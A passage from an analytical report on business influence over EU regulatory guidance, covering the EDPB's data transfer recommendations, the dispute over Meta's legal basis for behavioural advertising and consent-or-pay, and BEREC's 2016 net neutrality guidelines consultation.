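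The final text still doesn't go quite as far as industry wanted. DIGITALEUROPE (2020) had asked the Board to let exporters weigh the "actual likelihood and severity of risk". The final text instead requires an exporter to show that it has no reason to expect the law to be applied to its data at all, so it can't go ahead merely because it puts the chance of access at only 2%.

The table scores ten business requests against the final text. They come from the list that Ronco and colleagues published in December 2020, and the main items on that list also appear in trade associations' submissions. The table splits the call for a risk-based approach into three requests and leaves out two narrower drafting points. "Partly met" means that the Board changed what exporters may do, but less than requested.

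| Request | Final text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Let exporters consider how likely access is | Exporters may rely on practice if they document and corroborate it | Partly met |
| Match safeguards to the level of risk | No sliding scale, but a footnote makes the sensitivity of the data relevant | Partly met |
| Let exporters reuse earlier assessments | Exporters need not repeat the assessment for the same type of data and country | Met |
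| Stop treating cloud and remote access to readable data as always unlawful | Still no effective technical measure, but this matters only where a problematic law applies in practice | Partly met |
| Set less demanding encryption standards | Software no longer has to be "flawlessly" implemented, but control of the keys remains tight | Partly met |
| Align the text with the Commission's new contractual clauses | Both texts cover foreign practice, and exporters need not duplicate measures already in the clauses | Met |
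| Let exporters leave data in transit unencrypted where the risk is low | New warning that authorities may intercept data without the recipient's help | Refused |
| Make each sender responsible for its own onward transfers | The first exporter must still assess them | Refused |
| Drop the rule that only the exporter may hold the information that re-identifies pseudonymised data | Rule kept | Refused |
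| Create a central library on foreign law and an assessment template | Neither, only a longer list of possible sources | Refused |

Business scores four out of ten if each request met counts as one point and each request partly met counts as half a point. It scores at least six under Yackee's looser test, which counts any movement towards a request. It arguably scores seven, because the Board narrowed the onward transfers that exporters must assess from any that "may occur" to any "envisaged".

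Neither total measures importance, because some requests mattered more than others. The change on whether problematic law applies in practice helped companies more than all the refusals hurt them, since it decided whether many everyday transfers could continue. The requests also overlap. The concession on cloud services follows from the same change, as it consists of a new condition that problematic law must apply to the transfer in practice. The Board did not change its view of the technology. A quarter of submissions warned about localisation, largely in connection with these cloud and remote access cases, and the warnings seem to have won little beyond what the argument about practice had already won.

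noyb does worse on the same scale. The Board deleted the passage on notifying regulators, as noyb had asked. It kept the word "power" where noyb wanted "duty", and it allowed the consideration of practice that noyb wanted it to rule out. noyb had also asked for neutral information on foreign laws, from the Board or others, and the Board did not provide it. That is one request met out of four. JD Supra (2021) listed the deleted passage among the main changes as a requirement that had gone, so a company could count as a lighter burden what noyb could count as a closed loophole.

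Several changes made the guidance stricter. If a country's laws look acceptable on paper but its authorities ignore them, exporters must now treat the clauses as insufficient on their own. The Board also warned that encryption weakens over time, so agencies might store data now and decrypt it later. *EDPB's data transfer recommendations adopt a risk-based approach with teeth* (2021), from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, welcomed the more pragmatic approach but called the requirements a formidable challenge for most companies.

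### Why the text changed

Preference attainment does not show who caused a change, but the Board itself attributed several changes to comments received in the consultation, in an announcement reproduced in CR-online's *EDPB adopts final version of Recommendations on measures that supplement transfer tools*. Andrea Jelinek, who chaired the Board, said that it had clarified "some doubts expressed by stakeholders", in particular about the importance of examining public authorities' practices. She did not name the stakeholders, and she described the change as a clarification when it was in effect a change of policy.

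The Commission's new standard contractual clauses are the most serious rival explanation. The Commission published its draft clauses the day after the Board's draft appeared, and Ronco and colleagues complained in December that the two did not match. The American Chamber of Commerce in Romania argued that the Commission had looked for ways to let transfers continue while the Board had tried to end them. The Commission adopted the final clauses on 4 June 2021, two weeks before the Board finished its guidance. According to the IAPP article, the final clauses appeared to let companies consider a broader range of factors bearing on the risk of access. Thousands of companies would sign the clauses, and the Board could hardly keep telling them to ignore evidence that the clauses let them use.

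The Board may therefore have had to take account of practice regardless of the submissions it received. This doesn't rule out industry influence, because the Commission also consulted on its clauses, and companies may have persuaded the Commission first. If so, the Board's consultation record shows only the later stage of that influence.

The Board may also have been correcting a legal mistake in its draft. The Court's judgment referred to "the law and practices in force" in the destination country, and the Board quoted this phrase in a new footnote, with emphasis added. The draft had mentioned practice too, but it steered exporters towards legislation and let practice count only against a transfer. A careful lawyer could have spotted the problem without reading the submissions. But business groups had spent six weeks telling the Board that it had gone beyond the judgment, and the footnote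 directly addresses that complaint. If the submissions influenced the Board, it was probably because this argument was good, not because so many organisations filed.

The evidence for disagreement among national authorities is much weaker. Authorities that disliked the November draft may have won a majority by June. The Bulgarian letter shows that at least one business association tried to work through its national authority, but it doesn't show that the authority acted on the letter. Neither version of the Recommendations records which authorities argued for which wording.

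### How much to credit to industry

The change in wording narrowed the scope of the guidance, because transfers that the Board's November text would have stopped could now continue. The timing and legal force did not change. The text clearly moved towards business on its main request, and the Board's own explanation makes it likely that the consultation contributed, though how much is uncertain. Given the Commission's clauses and the wording of the judgment, the Board would probably have given some weight to practice even with far fewer submissions. The submissions may have mattered more for details, such as the use of other companies' experience as evidence, but the record does not link those details to any particular submission.

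## Meta's legal basis for advertising and the European Data Protection Board, 2018–2026

The consultation record on data transfers begins with a published draft, so it shows little about the drafting before that. Some private drafts of an earlier EDPB text, Guidelines 2/2019, later became public because noyb asked the Board for them. These guidelines explain when an online service may use personal data on the ground that its contract with the user requires it. Facebook relied on that ground to track Europeans for advertising, and the dispute has since led to a binding decision, an opinion, a promise of further guidelines and several court cases.

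### From consent to contract

Under the GDPR, an organisation may use personal data only if it has a legal basis, meaning one of six justifications that the law accepts. Three of them matter here:

- Consent applies when the person agrees. The person must be free to refuse and can withdraw consent at any time.
- Contract, in Article 6(1)(b), applies when the organisation needs the data to perform a contract with the person.
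- Legitimate interests, in Article 6(1)(f), applies when the organisation has a lawful interest, cannot pursue it as effectively in a less intrusive way, and the person's rights do not outweigh it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) warn companies against choosing this basis automatically because it looks less demanding than the others.

An online shop needs a customer's address to deliver a chair, but not their browsing history, so the contract basis covers the address and not the history. Facebook's case is harder because the answer depends on how one describes the contract. Facebook can offer a way to keep in touch with friends without tracking anyone, but if it promises a "personalised" service and its terms list personalised advertising as part of that, it can argue that tracking is necessary to deliver what it promised.

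Facebook switched its legal basis for advertising from consent to contract at midnight on 25 May 2018, as the GDPR began to apply. This benefited the company because users can refuse a consent request and keep the service, but can only reject a contract by leaving. On the same day, noyb filed complaints against Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, all owned by the company now called Meta.

Facebook had talked to its regulator beforehand. Its European headquarters are in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is its lead supervisor for the whole EU. According to noyb's *Overview over Cooperation between Irish DPC and Facebook*, the two held ten meetings about the new law between November 2017 and May 2018. In September 2018 Facebook wrote to the DPC that it "has not materially changed its compliance approach since these meetings". Two months later it told an Austrian court that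 it had developed its legal framework after extensive consultation with the DPC.

### The Irish draft

The DPC proposed that Europe's data protection authorities write joint guidance on the contract basis, and it led the drafting. noyb (2021) reported that the subgroup first met in April 2018. In October the DPC circulated a draft, with a paper that set out a "strict" approach and an alternative it called "freedom to contract".

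The strict approach was already established. In 2014 the EDPB's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, wrote that the contract basis did not cover data use that a company imposed on its customers and did not genuinely need. Under the Irish alternative, as noyb summarises it, data use could qualify if it was connected with or useful for the contract.

The Irish draft contained three examples, all about social networks that use data for advertising under their terms and conditions. In the first, a network could not use the contract basis to profile people who had no contract with it, and in the second, it had to be reasonably open about the tracking. But the draft cut the paragraphs explaining why online behavioural advertising, which selects adverts by tracking what people do, is not necessary for a contract.

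Other authorities objected strongly. The Board blacked out their names, so the released copy doesn't show how many commented. One wrote that the draft "reduces the GDPR to a pro forma instrument", because a company could write any use of data into its terms and then need neither consent nor a balancing of interests. In a comment that began "Contrary to everything we believe in (sorry, but it's true)", an authority pointed out that a social media account without tracking is perfectly possible. An authority also complained that about 90% of the group's earlier analysis of necessity had disappeared, including the relevant judgments of the Court of Justice. Two comments mentioned how often the examples involved social networks. The DPC replied that the strict approach was "not clearly supported in law".

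A memo from the Board's January 2019 plenary records a change in the team of rapporteurs. The DPC lost, and the Board took the strict approach in both the draft it published for consultation in April and the final Guidelines 2/2019, adopted on 8 October 2019. The Board wrote that, as a general rule, behavioural advertising is not necessary to perform a contract for online services. noyb adds that the DPC seems to have tried to delay publication. Citing POLITICO, noyb also reports that the DPC was the only authority to vote against the final text.

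Comparing the April draft with the October text would show none of this, because the authorities had settled the argument before the public saw either version.

### The Irish reply

noyb published the documents in December 2021. Its chairperson, Max Schrems, said that the DPC had agreed a "GDPR bypass" with Facebook and then tried to squeeze it into European guidelines. In a statement of 7 December, the DPC (2021) called the allegation that it had acted in bad faith "utterly untrue".

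The DPC said that the meetings took place between late 2017 and March 2018, that it held similar meetings with many organisations, as other authorities did, and that Irish law made such consultation part of its job. It said it gave Facebook "high level feedback" but never approved, negotiated or jointly developed the company's position, and that it discussed the contract basis only to probe Facebook's reasoning. It added that at one meeting in early 2018, held at another authority's offices with several authorities present, Facebook explained which legal bases it was considering.

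According to the DPC, this meeting led it to tell its colleagues that relying on the contract basis might be a problem, and to propose the guidelines. As lead rapporteur, it then drafted a position from the Working Party's earlier guidance and its own legal analysis, which reflected contract law in the common law tradition. When it was clear that the subgroup would not agree, the DPC wrote a new version that adopted the majority's views. It said the final guidelines were built on this version, with "comparatively minor adjustments". A single early working document shows only the range of views at one moment.

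The DPC also confirmed to The Irish Times that it had written the disputed draft, and said there was "absolutely nothing unusual" about it (*Max Schrems accuses DPC of lobbying other European regulators*).

Both sides accept that the DPC met Facebook, proposed the guidelines, wrote the October draft and failed to persuade its colleagues. They disagree about what happened next and why the DPC took its position. noyb assumes that another authority replaced the DPC as leader and wrote the later drafts. The January memo supports the claim that the leader changed, but nobody outside the Board can tell who wrote the later drafts. noyb lists them in its overview and says there that it had not yet analysed them in detail. The DPC could also have written a compromise before handing over.

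The DPC wrote three examples that would permit Facebook's business model shortly after a series of meetings with the company, which supports noyb's view of its motive. But noyb's documents include no request from Facebook about the guidelines and no promise from the DPC. Facebook described the meetings to the Austrian court as consultation, which is weaker than the agreement that noyb alleges. The examples could also have an innocent explanation. Common law judges tend to start from what the parties wrote down, so an Irish lawyer could sincerely believe that the terms of a contract determine what is necessary to perform it. The DPC held that view for years afterwards, which is as consistent with sincere belief as with capture.

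The DPC's position was also a problem regardless of its motives, because it was arguing for a broad reading of the contract basis while handling noyb's complaint against Facebook, which depended on the same question. If the guidelines had followed the Irish draft, they would have largely decided the complaint in Facebook's favour. But an authority that supervises large companies will nearly always have open cases on the subjects it knows best, and the Board would lose much of its expertise if it excluded such authorities from drafting.

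There is therefore good evidence that the DPC, Meta's own regulator, argued privately for a reading of the law that suited the company, but only weak evidence that Meta prompted it to do so. The DPC has not released records of the ten meetings, which might show whether Meta did.

### From guidelines to a binding decision

Firms generally follow guidance, but Facebook did not change its practice after October 2019. According to Parrillo, American firms follow guidance when they need a regulator's approval or goodwill. This may explain why Facebook did not, since the regulator that mattered most to it, the DPC, disagreed with the guidelines. In a draft decision on noyb's complaint, which it sent to other authorities on 6 October 2021, the DPC found that Facebook could rely on its terms and conditions.

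Under the GDPR, the lead authority shows its draft decision to the other authorities concerned, and if it can't resolve their objections, the Board settles the dispute in a decision that binds all of them. Ten of the 47 authorities that the DPC consulted raised objections, mainly about the contract basis. On 5 December 2022 the Board sided with them. It reasoned much as it had in Guidelines 2/2019 and found that advertising based on tracking was not necessary for the contract between Facebook and its users.

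The DPC had to put the Board's conclusions into its final decision. Its 2021 draft had proposed fining Facebook at most €36 million for explaining its data use badly, but in January 2023 it announced fines of €210 million for Facebook and €180 million for Instagram. The guidelines, which Facebook had ignored for more than three years, helped settle the outcome only after the Board restated their reasoning in a form that bound the DPC.

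The DPC accepted the finding on contract but objected to the Board's further instruction to open a new investigation into how Facebook and Instagram used sensitive data. It sued, arguing that the Board had no power to direct an independent authority to do this. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, rejected the challenge on 29 January 2025 in *Data Protection Commission v European Data Protection Board*. The Brussels Times' *Personal data* reported the outcome as an order to the Irish regulator to increase its vigilance over Meta.

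Meta moved to its third legal basis, legitimate interests, in April 2023. That July, the EU Court of Justice ruled in a German competition case that a social network could not normally use this basis for personalised advertising without users' consent. It added that users who refuse tracking must be able to keep using the service through an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee", and this remark shaped the rest of the dispute.

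### Consent or pay

In November 2023 Meta returned to consent as its legal basis for advertising. European users could either agree to tracking and use Facebook and Instagram for free, or pay a monthly subscription, from €9.99 on the web, for a version without adverts. Many European newspapers already used similar models, known as "consent or pay".

noyb soon complained to the Austrian authority that the fee made refusal unrealistic. It put the cost for a user with linked Facebook and Instagram accounts at €251.88 a year, and calculated that if the makers of all 35 apps on a typical phone charged the same, privacy would cost €8,815.80. In February 2024, 28 civil society groups, including noyb, wrote to the Board asking it to oppose the model. They feared that other companies would copy it and that only people with money to spare would be able to refuse tracking. The €8,815.80 figure is an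 extrapolation from one company's price and does not predict what most apps would charge, but it does illustrate the groups' worry that a choice which looks affordable for one service may not be affordable across all of them.

By then the Dutch, Norwegian and Hamburg data protection authorities had already taken the question to the Board, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB issues opinion on 'pay or consent' model for behavioral advertising*. Under Article 64(2) of the GDPR, any authority can ask the Board for an opinion on a matter of general application, as the Irish regulator later did about AI models. The Board then has eight weeks to answer, or fourteen if it extends the deadline. This leaves no time for a public consultation, so there is no published draft or set of submissions to compare with the final opinion. The question these three authorities took up in 2024 was one that Meta's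 critics wanted answered, whereas a different public authority had taken up a position close to Meta's in 2018.

The Board adopted Opinion 08/2024 on 17 April 2024. It covers only large online platforms. The Board concluded that in most cases such platforms can't obtain valid consent if they offer users nothing but a choice between tracking and a fee. It based this on the requirement that consent be "freely given", which it tested in four ways, listed in PPC Land's *EU Data Watchdog*:

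- Conditionality: a platform should not set the fee so high that it pushes people into consenting.
- Detriment: people who refuse should not suffer for it, for example by losing access to a service.
- Imbalance of power: a dominant platform must take account of how little choice its users may have.
- Granularity: people should be able to agree to one purpose and refuse another.

The Board also wrote, in a passage quoted by Nordot, that platforms charging the fee the Court had mentioned "should give significant consideration" to offering a further alternative that is free and has no behavioural advertising. This version could show adverts that use little or no personal data, such as one for running shoes beside an article about marathons.

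Meta read the Court's remark as permission to charge, with only the size of the fee left to settle. The Board relied on the words "if necessary" to argue that a platform must explain why it needs a fee at all when it could show less intrusive adverts. Meta had not yet launched a subscription, so the Court was not ruling on one, and its wording gives some support to both readings. The Board's argument about free choice is stronger for a platform that people find hard to leave than for a newspaper with dozens of competitors, which is presumably why the Board limited its opinion to large platforms.

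Meta changed its offer in November 2024. It cut the subscription price by about 40% and gave users a free option with less personalised adverts, which was close to what the Board had suggested. It said it was meeting demands from EU regulators that went beyond the law. The Board's non-binding opinion probably contributed, but the European Commission's power to fine Meta was a more immediate reason to act. The Commission was pursuing Meta over the same model under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, and fined it €200 million in April 2025.

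### The stakeholder event and the missing guidelines

When the Board adopted the opinion, it promised guidelines on consent or pay that would cover companies of all kinds, and it said it would consult interested parties. On 18 November 2024, before publishing a draft, it held an online event to collect their views.

The Board now holds such events regularly. They let companies and campaigners speak at a stage that used to be closed to them, when the text is still easy to change. They also leave a thinner record than a written consultation, in which the Board publishes every submission. Attendees can influence the first draft, but outsiders later see only the draft. An industry with many companies and trade associations can also fill more places than the few groups that work on privacy full time.

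In October 2025 the authorities considered setting up a permanent stakeholder group. According to the minutes (EDPB, 2025), members wanted clear rules to ensure balanced representation and prevent conflicts of interest, and some thought that improving consultations and questionnaires might matter more. They put off the decision. At the same meeting they agreed to hold an event on anonymisation but insisted on targeted questions and a clear timetable.

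The EDPB's *Final Minutes 121st meeting* (2026) record that by June 2026 the secretariat was working out how many events a year the Board had the capacity to hold. Members also agreed to publish a report on a March event about political advertising. For an FAQ on another law, the Data Act, they planned to ask for written comments both before drafting and after approving a first version. Written comments from before the draft would make influence easier to trace, because they would show early requests.

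The consent-or-pay guidelines have been slow to appear. Contentpass (2025), a Berlin company that sells consent-or-pay systems to publishers, urged the Board on 6 October 2025 to adopt its position at the plenary two days later. It complained that the 2024 opinion had left everyone except large platforms in legal uncertainty, which it called untenable for most European publishers. Contentpass had a commercial interest in a favourable answer, but the complaint was reasonable for publishers who were unsure whether they could charge readers for refusing tracking.

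The plenary did not adopt a text. The lead rapporteur asked members for direction on the general approach and on a statement about how a person's dependence on a service affects whether consent is valid. A majority voted to keep both. The Board held the discussion in confidence, and the public minutes don't describe the approach or identify who opposed it. Someone evidently wanted a different approach, since the rapporteur would otherwise have had little reason to ask, but nothing in the minutes connects that view with any company.

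The EDPB's work programme of February 2026 still listed guidelines on consent or pay, but without the asterisk that marked guidelines already put out for consultation (EDPB, 2026). The June 2026 minutes contain no item on the subject, and there was no sign of a public draft in early December, more than two and a half years after the EDPB promised them. The next plenary was scheduled for 15 and 16 December (EDPB, 2026).

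Any of several things could explain the delay. The Board has been drafting joint guidelines with the Commission on how the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act fit together, and Digital Watch's *Public consultation* reported that the October 2025 draft raises doubts about "pay or accept" models. In June 2026 the rapporteur expected a final version to reach the plenary towards the end of the year, followed by translation and a further round of adoption. Meta's court case over the opinion was also unresolved, and the EU legislature was considering changes to the GDPR. There is no evidence that lobbying caused the delay.

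Without waiting for the Board, four European publishers' organisations warned lawmakers on 3 December 2026 about the consent rules in the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's package of amendments. They said the rules could cost news titles that rely on advertising up to 90% of their advertising revenue. EPC's *European press publishers warn Digital Omnibus consent rules could cut ad revenue* (2026) asks legislators to urgently assess the effect on independent journalism. The figure comes from the industry and is an upper limit, so it is a poor guide to the likely loss. For publishers, though, the legislation may matter more than the guidelines.

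### The British answer

The UK, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, moved faster. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asked for views on consent or pay in March 2024 and published guidance in January 2025. The guidance covers newspapers as well as large platforms. A company may use consent or pay if it can show that people consent freely. The ICO told companies to assess the balance of power between them and their users, whether the fee is appropriate, whether the paid and free versions are equivalent, and whether they have built privacy into the design.

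These factors overlap a good deal with the Board's. The main difference is that the Board started from the view that most large platforms would fail the test if they offered only two options, whereas the ICO left each company to make its case and did not press for a third, free option in the same way. When Meta announced a British subscription in September 2025, starting at £2.99 a month, the ICO welcomed it. Five months earlier, the Commission had fined Meta over its EU version, although under a different law.

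Contentpass described the ICO's guidance as binding, in contrast to the situation in the EU. The guidance isn't binding, but a publisher with clear guidance from the only regulator that can fine it may see little practical difference. The ICO could also act more quickly because it decides alone, while the Board needs a majority of some thirty authorities.

### Can a company sue over guidance?

On 27 June 2024, Meta also asked the General Court to annul Opinion 08/2024 and order the Board to pay compensation, according to EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 27 June 2024* (2024). Meta argued that Article 64(2) of the GDPR, which lets the Board issue such opinions, was itself unlawful or inapplicable. Because Meta was challenging legislation, the court notified the Council of the EU, one of the bodies that had passed the GDPR. The Council informed national governments of the case in *Case before the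 General Court of the European Union* (2024).

A company can bring such an action only against an act that is meant to have binding legal effects. If the act is addressed to someone else, it must also concern the company directly. On 29 April 2025, the General Court held in *Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd v European Data Protection Board* (2025) that the opinion did not meet the first condition, so Meta could not challenge it. The court acknowledged words in the opinion such as "should", which Meta had pointed to, but did not think they made it binding. It also rejected Meta's claim for compensation as manifestly unfounded, on the question of whether the opinion had caused the alleged loss.

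A Meta representative told MLex, a regulatory news service, that the company was disappointed the court would not rule on whether the opinion was valid. Meta appealed on 10 July 2025, according to LexisNexis' *Meta appeals to CJEU against General Court order* (2025). MLex's *Meta's appeal over 'consent or pay' rejection published by top EU Court* (2025) reported that Meta accused the General Court of "contradictory and insufficient reasoning". The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on the appeal by early December 2026.

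In the meantime, the Court of Justice ruled on a related case. In 2021 the Board issued a binding decision about WhatsApp's failure to inform people properly, and the DPC then fined the company €225 million. WhatsApp sued the Board, but the General Court dismissed the action in 2022. It saw the Board's decision as an intermediate step and thought WhatsApp could challenge only the DPC's final decision, in an Irish court. The Court of Justice disagreed on 10 February 2026. According to the CJEU's *GDPR* (2026), a press release on the judgment, the Board's decision was its final position, bound every authority concerned and left them no discretion over the result. WhatsApp could therefore sue the Board directly, and the case went back to the General Court, which still has to decide whether WhatsApp broke the law.

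| EDPB text | Legal effect | Can a company sue the Board directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Binding decision | Binds the authorities concerned | Yes, if it directly concerns the company (WhatsApp, 2026) |
| Opinion | Doesn't bind, but an authority that departs from it can face a binding decision | No, according to the General Court in 2025, with an appeal pending |
| Guidelines | Don't bind | Probably not, since they have even less legal effect than an opinion |

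DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, thinks the WhatsApp judgment may open non-binding opinions to challenge too, because the Court looked at the substance of the Board's act and not its form. The strongest support for this is Article 65 of the GDPR, which lets any other authority concerned refer a matter to the Board if an authority does not follow an opinion. The Board can then impose its view in a binding decision. But an authority that receives an opinion still has a choice, at least until the Board acts again, and the WhatsApp judgment relied on the authorities having no choice. On that reasoning, Meta's appeal looks more likely to fail than succeed.

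Critics regard this as a gap in the rule of law. Barczentewicz argues in *Meta v EDPB and what really needs to change in the GDPR* that the Board behaves like an unaccountable legislator, because its guidance is non-binding in theory but easily becomes law in practice, even where it stretches the GDPR beyond its intended scope. Meta's experience offers some support for this argument, since the company changed its product within seven months of an opinion that the General Court considered binding on no one. A company that believes the guidance is wrong has to ignore it, wait for a fine and then contest the fine.

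Once an authority applies the Board's reading to a company, the company can still challenge that decision in a national court, which can ask the Court of Justice what the GDPR means or whether an EU text is valid. The CJEU's *The General Court dismisses as inadmissible the action brought by WhatsApp* (2022) explains that the General Court relied on this route when it dismissed WhatsApp's action. The French banking federation used the same route against guidelines from the European Banking Authority.

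The reply is legally sound, but the route is slow and expensive. The DPC began investigating WhatsApp in December 2018, and more than seven years later no EU court had ruled on whether the company broke the law. A small publisher may prefer to comply with guidance it thinks is wrong. Critics of the Board seldom mention that the same difficulty affects the people the GDPR protects. If the Board's guidelines were too lenient, a user could not have them annulled either. The user would have to complain about a particular company and then challenge the authority's response.

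Direct review of opinions would also have disadvantages for companies. They would have about two months to sue, and under EU case law a party that clearly could have challenged an act directly, but did not, generally cannot contest its validity later in a national court. Companies would therefore have to sue over each opinion that might matter to them or risk losing the chance to contest it. The largest companies would find it easiest to bring that many cases.

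## European net neutrality guidelines, 2016

In the summer of 2016, Europe's telecoms regulators received 481,547 submissions on their draft net neutrality guidelines, most of them through campaign websites. The EDPB's data transfer guidance received 195. If business gets favourable guidance because few other people pay attention, telecoms companies should have found the net neutrality guidelines harder to influence than most.

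Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic on their networks the same, regardless of who sends it or what it contains. A provider that follows it doesn't slow down a rival's video service or charge websites to load faster.

### The regulation and its gaps

The EU adopted its open internet regulation in November 2015. It required providers to treat traffic equally, with exceptions, and had national telecoms regulators enforce this. It also required the Body of European Regulators for Electronic Communications (BEREC), in which those regulators sit, to write guidelines by 30 August 2016, after consulting stakeholders and in close cooperation with the European Commission. Unlike the EDPB, BEREC had to consult and meet a fixed deadline, so interested parties knew the timetable months ahead.

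National regulators should take "utmost account" of the guidelines, which had plenty to settle. Woods (2016), a law professor, wrote during the consultation that the regulation's "open-textured" drafting left users' protection and providers' freedom uncertain, and picked out three problems:

- Zero-rating means that a provider doesn't count certain apps towards a customer's data cap. The regulation never mentions it. It allows agreements on price and data volume as long as they don't limit users' rights.
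- Traffic management means handling some traffic differently, for instance because a video call suffers more from delay than an email does. The regulation allows this if it is reasonable and responds to technical needs, but not for commercial reasons.
- Specialised services run over the same network as the internet but with assured quality, such as television over a broadband line. The regulation allows them if they need special treatment and leave enough capacity for ordinary internet access.

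These details affect who can compete. If a mobile operator zero-rates one music service, its customers can stream from that service without using their data allowance, while streaming from a start-up's app counts against it.

BEREC consulted outsiders before drafting the guidelines. According to its press release (BEREC, 2016), it met European-level stakeholders in December 2015 and held a workshop with academic, legal and technical experts in February 2016. European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of campaign groups, attended a meeting for civil society on 15 December. In its report on that meeting, EDRi (2016) looked ahead to the public consultation and noted that the US telecoms regulator had received 3.7 million responses on the same subject.

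### Half a million responses

BEREC published its draft on 6 June 2016 and took comments for six weeks. It asked for contributions "preferably in English" that referred to particular paragraphs (BEREC, 2016). Its three other consultations that year drew 11, 7 and 9 contributions (BEREC Office, *2016 Consolidated Annual Activity Report*, 2017).

BEREC (2016) reported that most of the 481,547 responses to the consultation came from campaigns run by civil society groups. The campaigns supplied a default text, and supporters could back all or part of it. Some campaign sites sent the email for the supporter, while other supporters sent the text from their own accounts. BEREC didn't publish a figure for each campaign, but its register, *Public Consultations*, shows separate batches of emails filed under the names of Avaaz, an online campaigning organisation, and two North American groups, OpenMedia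 and Fight for the Future.

epicenter.works' *Over 500,000 comments to EU regulators* (2016), a statement by a coalition of campaign groups, gives a total of 510,370 comments, nearly 29,000 more than BEREC counted. BEREC included only contributions that arrived before the deadline, which may explain some of the difference.

These emails had more substance than form letters often do. The version in a sample from Avaaz (2016) told BEREC that regulators in Brazil, the United States and India had adopted strong rules after an overwhelming public response, and asked it to amend the draft in line with a linked policy analysis. The email combined a supporter's name and general view with the detail BEREC had asked for, which the campaign's lawyers supplied.

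BEREC published the final guidelines 43 days after the consultation closed. Its staff would have had to read about 11,000 responses a day, including weekends, to read each one separately. They still did a lot of work, and the BEREC Office, the small agency that supports BEREC, reported "excessive hours of overtime" for some of them.

In its report, BEREC grouped respondents by type, such as internet providers, content companies and civil society, and summarised each group's arguments. Civil society included both individuals' emails and consumer organisations' legal analyses. BEREC didn't say how many people held each view, and it answered an argument the same way whether it came from one operator or a hundred thousand emails. BT, Telecom Italia and Telenor each filed submissions, and operators' objections take up much of the report.

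### The 5G Manifesto

In July 2016, while the consultation was still open, a group of large telecoms operators and equipment makers published a "5G Manifesto". They set out plans for launching 5G, then the next generation of mobile networks, and warned that BEREC's draft would probably delay investment by making returns so uncertain. The campaign coalition described this as a demand to "water down" the rules in exchange for investment.

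The technical argument behind the manifesto concerned network slicing, in which a 5G operator divides one physical network into virtual "slices" with different speeds and delays, for instance one for factory robots and another for phones. Operators told BEREC that its draft would hamper this, and asked it to delete a sentence requiring providers to handle internet traffic without regard to sender or receiver. BT's response to the consultation, *Net Neutrality* (2016), has a separate section on driving the adoption of 5G.

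Content companies and campaigners replied that an open internet creates the demand for faster networks. Some content companies added that the operators' demands "have not yet been supported by evidence". That complaint was fair, since operators can easily threaten to delay investment and nobody can check the threat until years later. But the operators were also genuinely uncertain, because the draft didn't explain how slicing fitted into the rules.

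BEREC answered that the regulation applied to 5G as it did to any other technology. An operator could use a slice for ordinary internet access under the ordinary rules, or for a specialised service if it met the conditions for those services. BEREC added in a footnote that slicing could deliver specialised services. This gave operators some reassurance but no new permission.

### From draft to final

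BEREC changed about a quarter of the paragraphs in response to comments, but ITPro's *EU publishes net neutrality guidelines*, a trade press report, called the final document "not that different" from the draft. The table compares the main requests with the result, as BEREC explained it. "Campaigners" includes the content companies that often made the same requests.

| Question | Operators wanted | Campaigners wanted | Final text | Closer to |
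|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-rating in general | A more favourable approach | A ban on all or certain forms | Case-by-case assessment, as in the draft | Neither |
| Zero-rated apps that keep working when the data cap blocks everything else | Permission | A ban | Still an infringement | Campaigners |
| Approval before launch | None | Prior checks on specialised services | Not required, but regulators can still intervene | Operators |
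| Whether a specialised service must be "objectively necessary" | Drop the test | Tighten it | Test kept and used more consistently | Campaigners |
| Specialised services that slow the same customer's internet | More flexibility | Forbid, with rare exceptions | Allowed where unavoidable, with conditions | Between the two |
| Sorting traffic into categories | Freedom to choose methods | Sort by technical need, not type of app | Clearer reference to technical need | Campaigners |
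| Encrypted traffic | Freedom to treat it differently | Protection | Protection kept | Campaigners |
| 5G | Delete the sentence on sender and receiver | No weakening | Explanatory footnote | Neither |

Campaigners argued that zero-rating encouraged providers to keep data caps low, because a free app is worth more to a customer who is short of data. They cited the Netherlands, where the law had stopped providers from zero-rating their own apps and the largest operator had raised its mobile data caps at no extra cost. Operators said that zero-rating helped customers try streaming without worrying about the bill, and gave providers another way to compete. BEREC told both sides that the regulation limited zero-rating but did not ban it outright, and that BEREC could not add rules of its own.

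Campaigners had two main objections to the draft's treatment of specialised services. As epicenter.works, an Austrian digital rights group, set out in its analysis, the provider could decide for itself what quality its service needed, and the service could take capacity from the customer's internet connection, so that the provider sold the same capacity twice. BEREC dealt with much of the first objection by referring to "specific levels of quality" that were objectively necessary. It largely rejected the second, because television over an old copper line inevitably takes some bandwidth from web browsing. It accepted such losses where they were unavoidable, provided that customers knew about them, controlled how they used the capacity and could still get the speeds in their contracts.

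Operators had more success in changing the technical descriptions. The draft had described specialised services as "logically separated" from internet access and subject to "strict admission control". Operators pointed out that legislators had debated and rejected the phrase "logically separated". BEREC kept logical separation only as one possible method and deleted the sentence on strict admission control, because it considered both too prescriptive. It also removed wording that seemed to require operators to justify traffic management in advance, and acknowledged that the regulation gave national regulators no power over advertised speeds.

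Some changes had support from all sides. Operators, content companies and some civil society groups all warned that the draft might stop networks from constantly filtering traffic with forged sender addresses, which are common in cyberattacks. BEREC said that such filtering was justified. Under preference attainment, this counts as a success for both operators and their opponents.

Operators were less successful on timing. Some wanted national regulators to be free to wait at least 12 months before assessing providers against the guidelines. BEREC did not offer this delay in its reply, and it insisted that the regulation's transparency rules covered existing contracts as well as new ones.

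Operators obtained useful clarifications and some relief from detailed requirements, while campaigners kept most of what they liked in the draft and won some concessions on technical tests. In a statement quoted in Capacity Media's *BEREC publishes guidelines for EU regulations on net neutrality* (2016), campaigners called the rules "a resounding victory for net neutrality", so long as national regulators enforced them properly.

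### Enforcement and the Court of Justice

Under case-by-case assessment, a zero-rated offer could stay on sale until a national regulator examined it, and operators went on selling such offers in most EU countries. In a submission for European Digital Rights, epicenter.works (2018) complained that national regulators had failed to act even where its members had found evidence of serious violations. BEUC (2018), the European consumer organisation, praised the guidelines on many points but wanted more specific rules on zero-rating.

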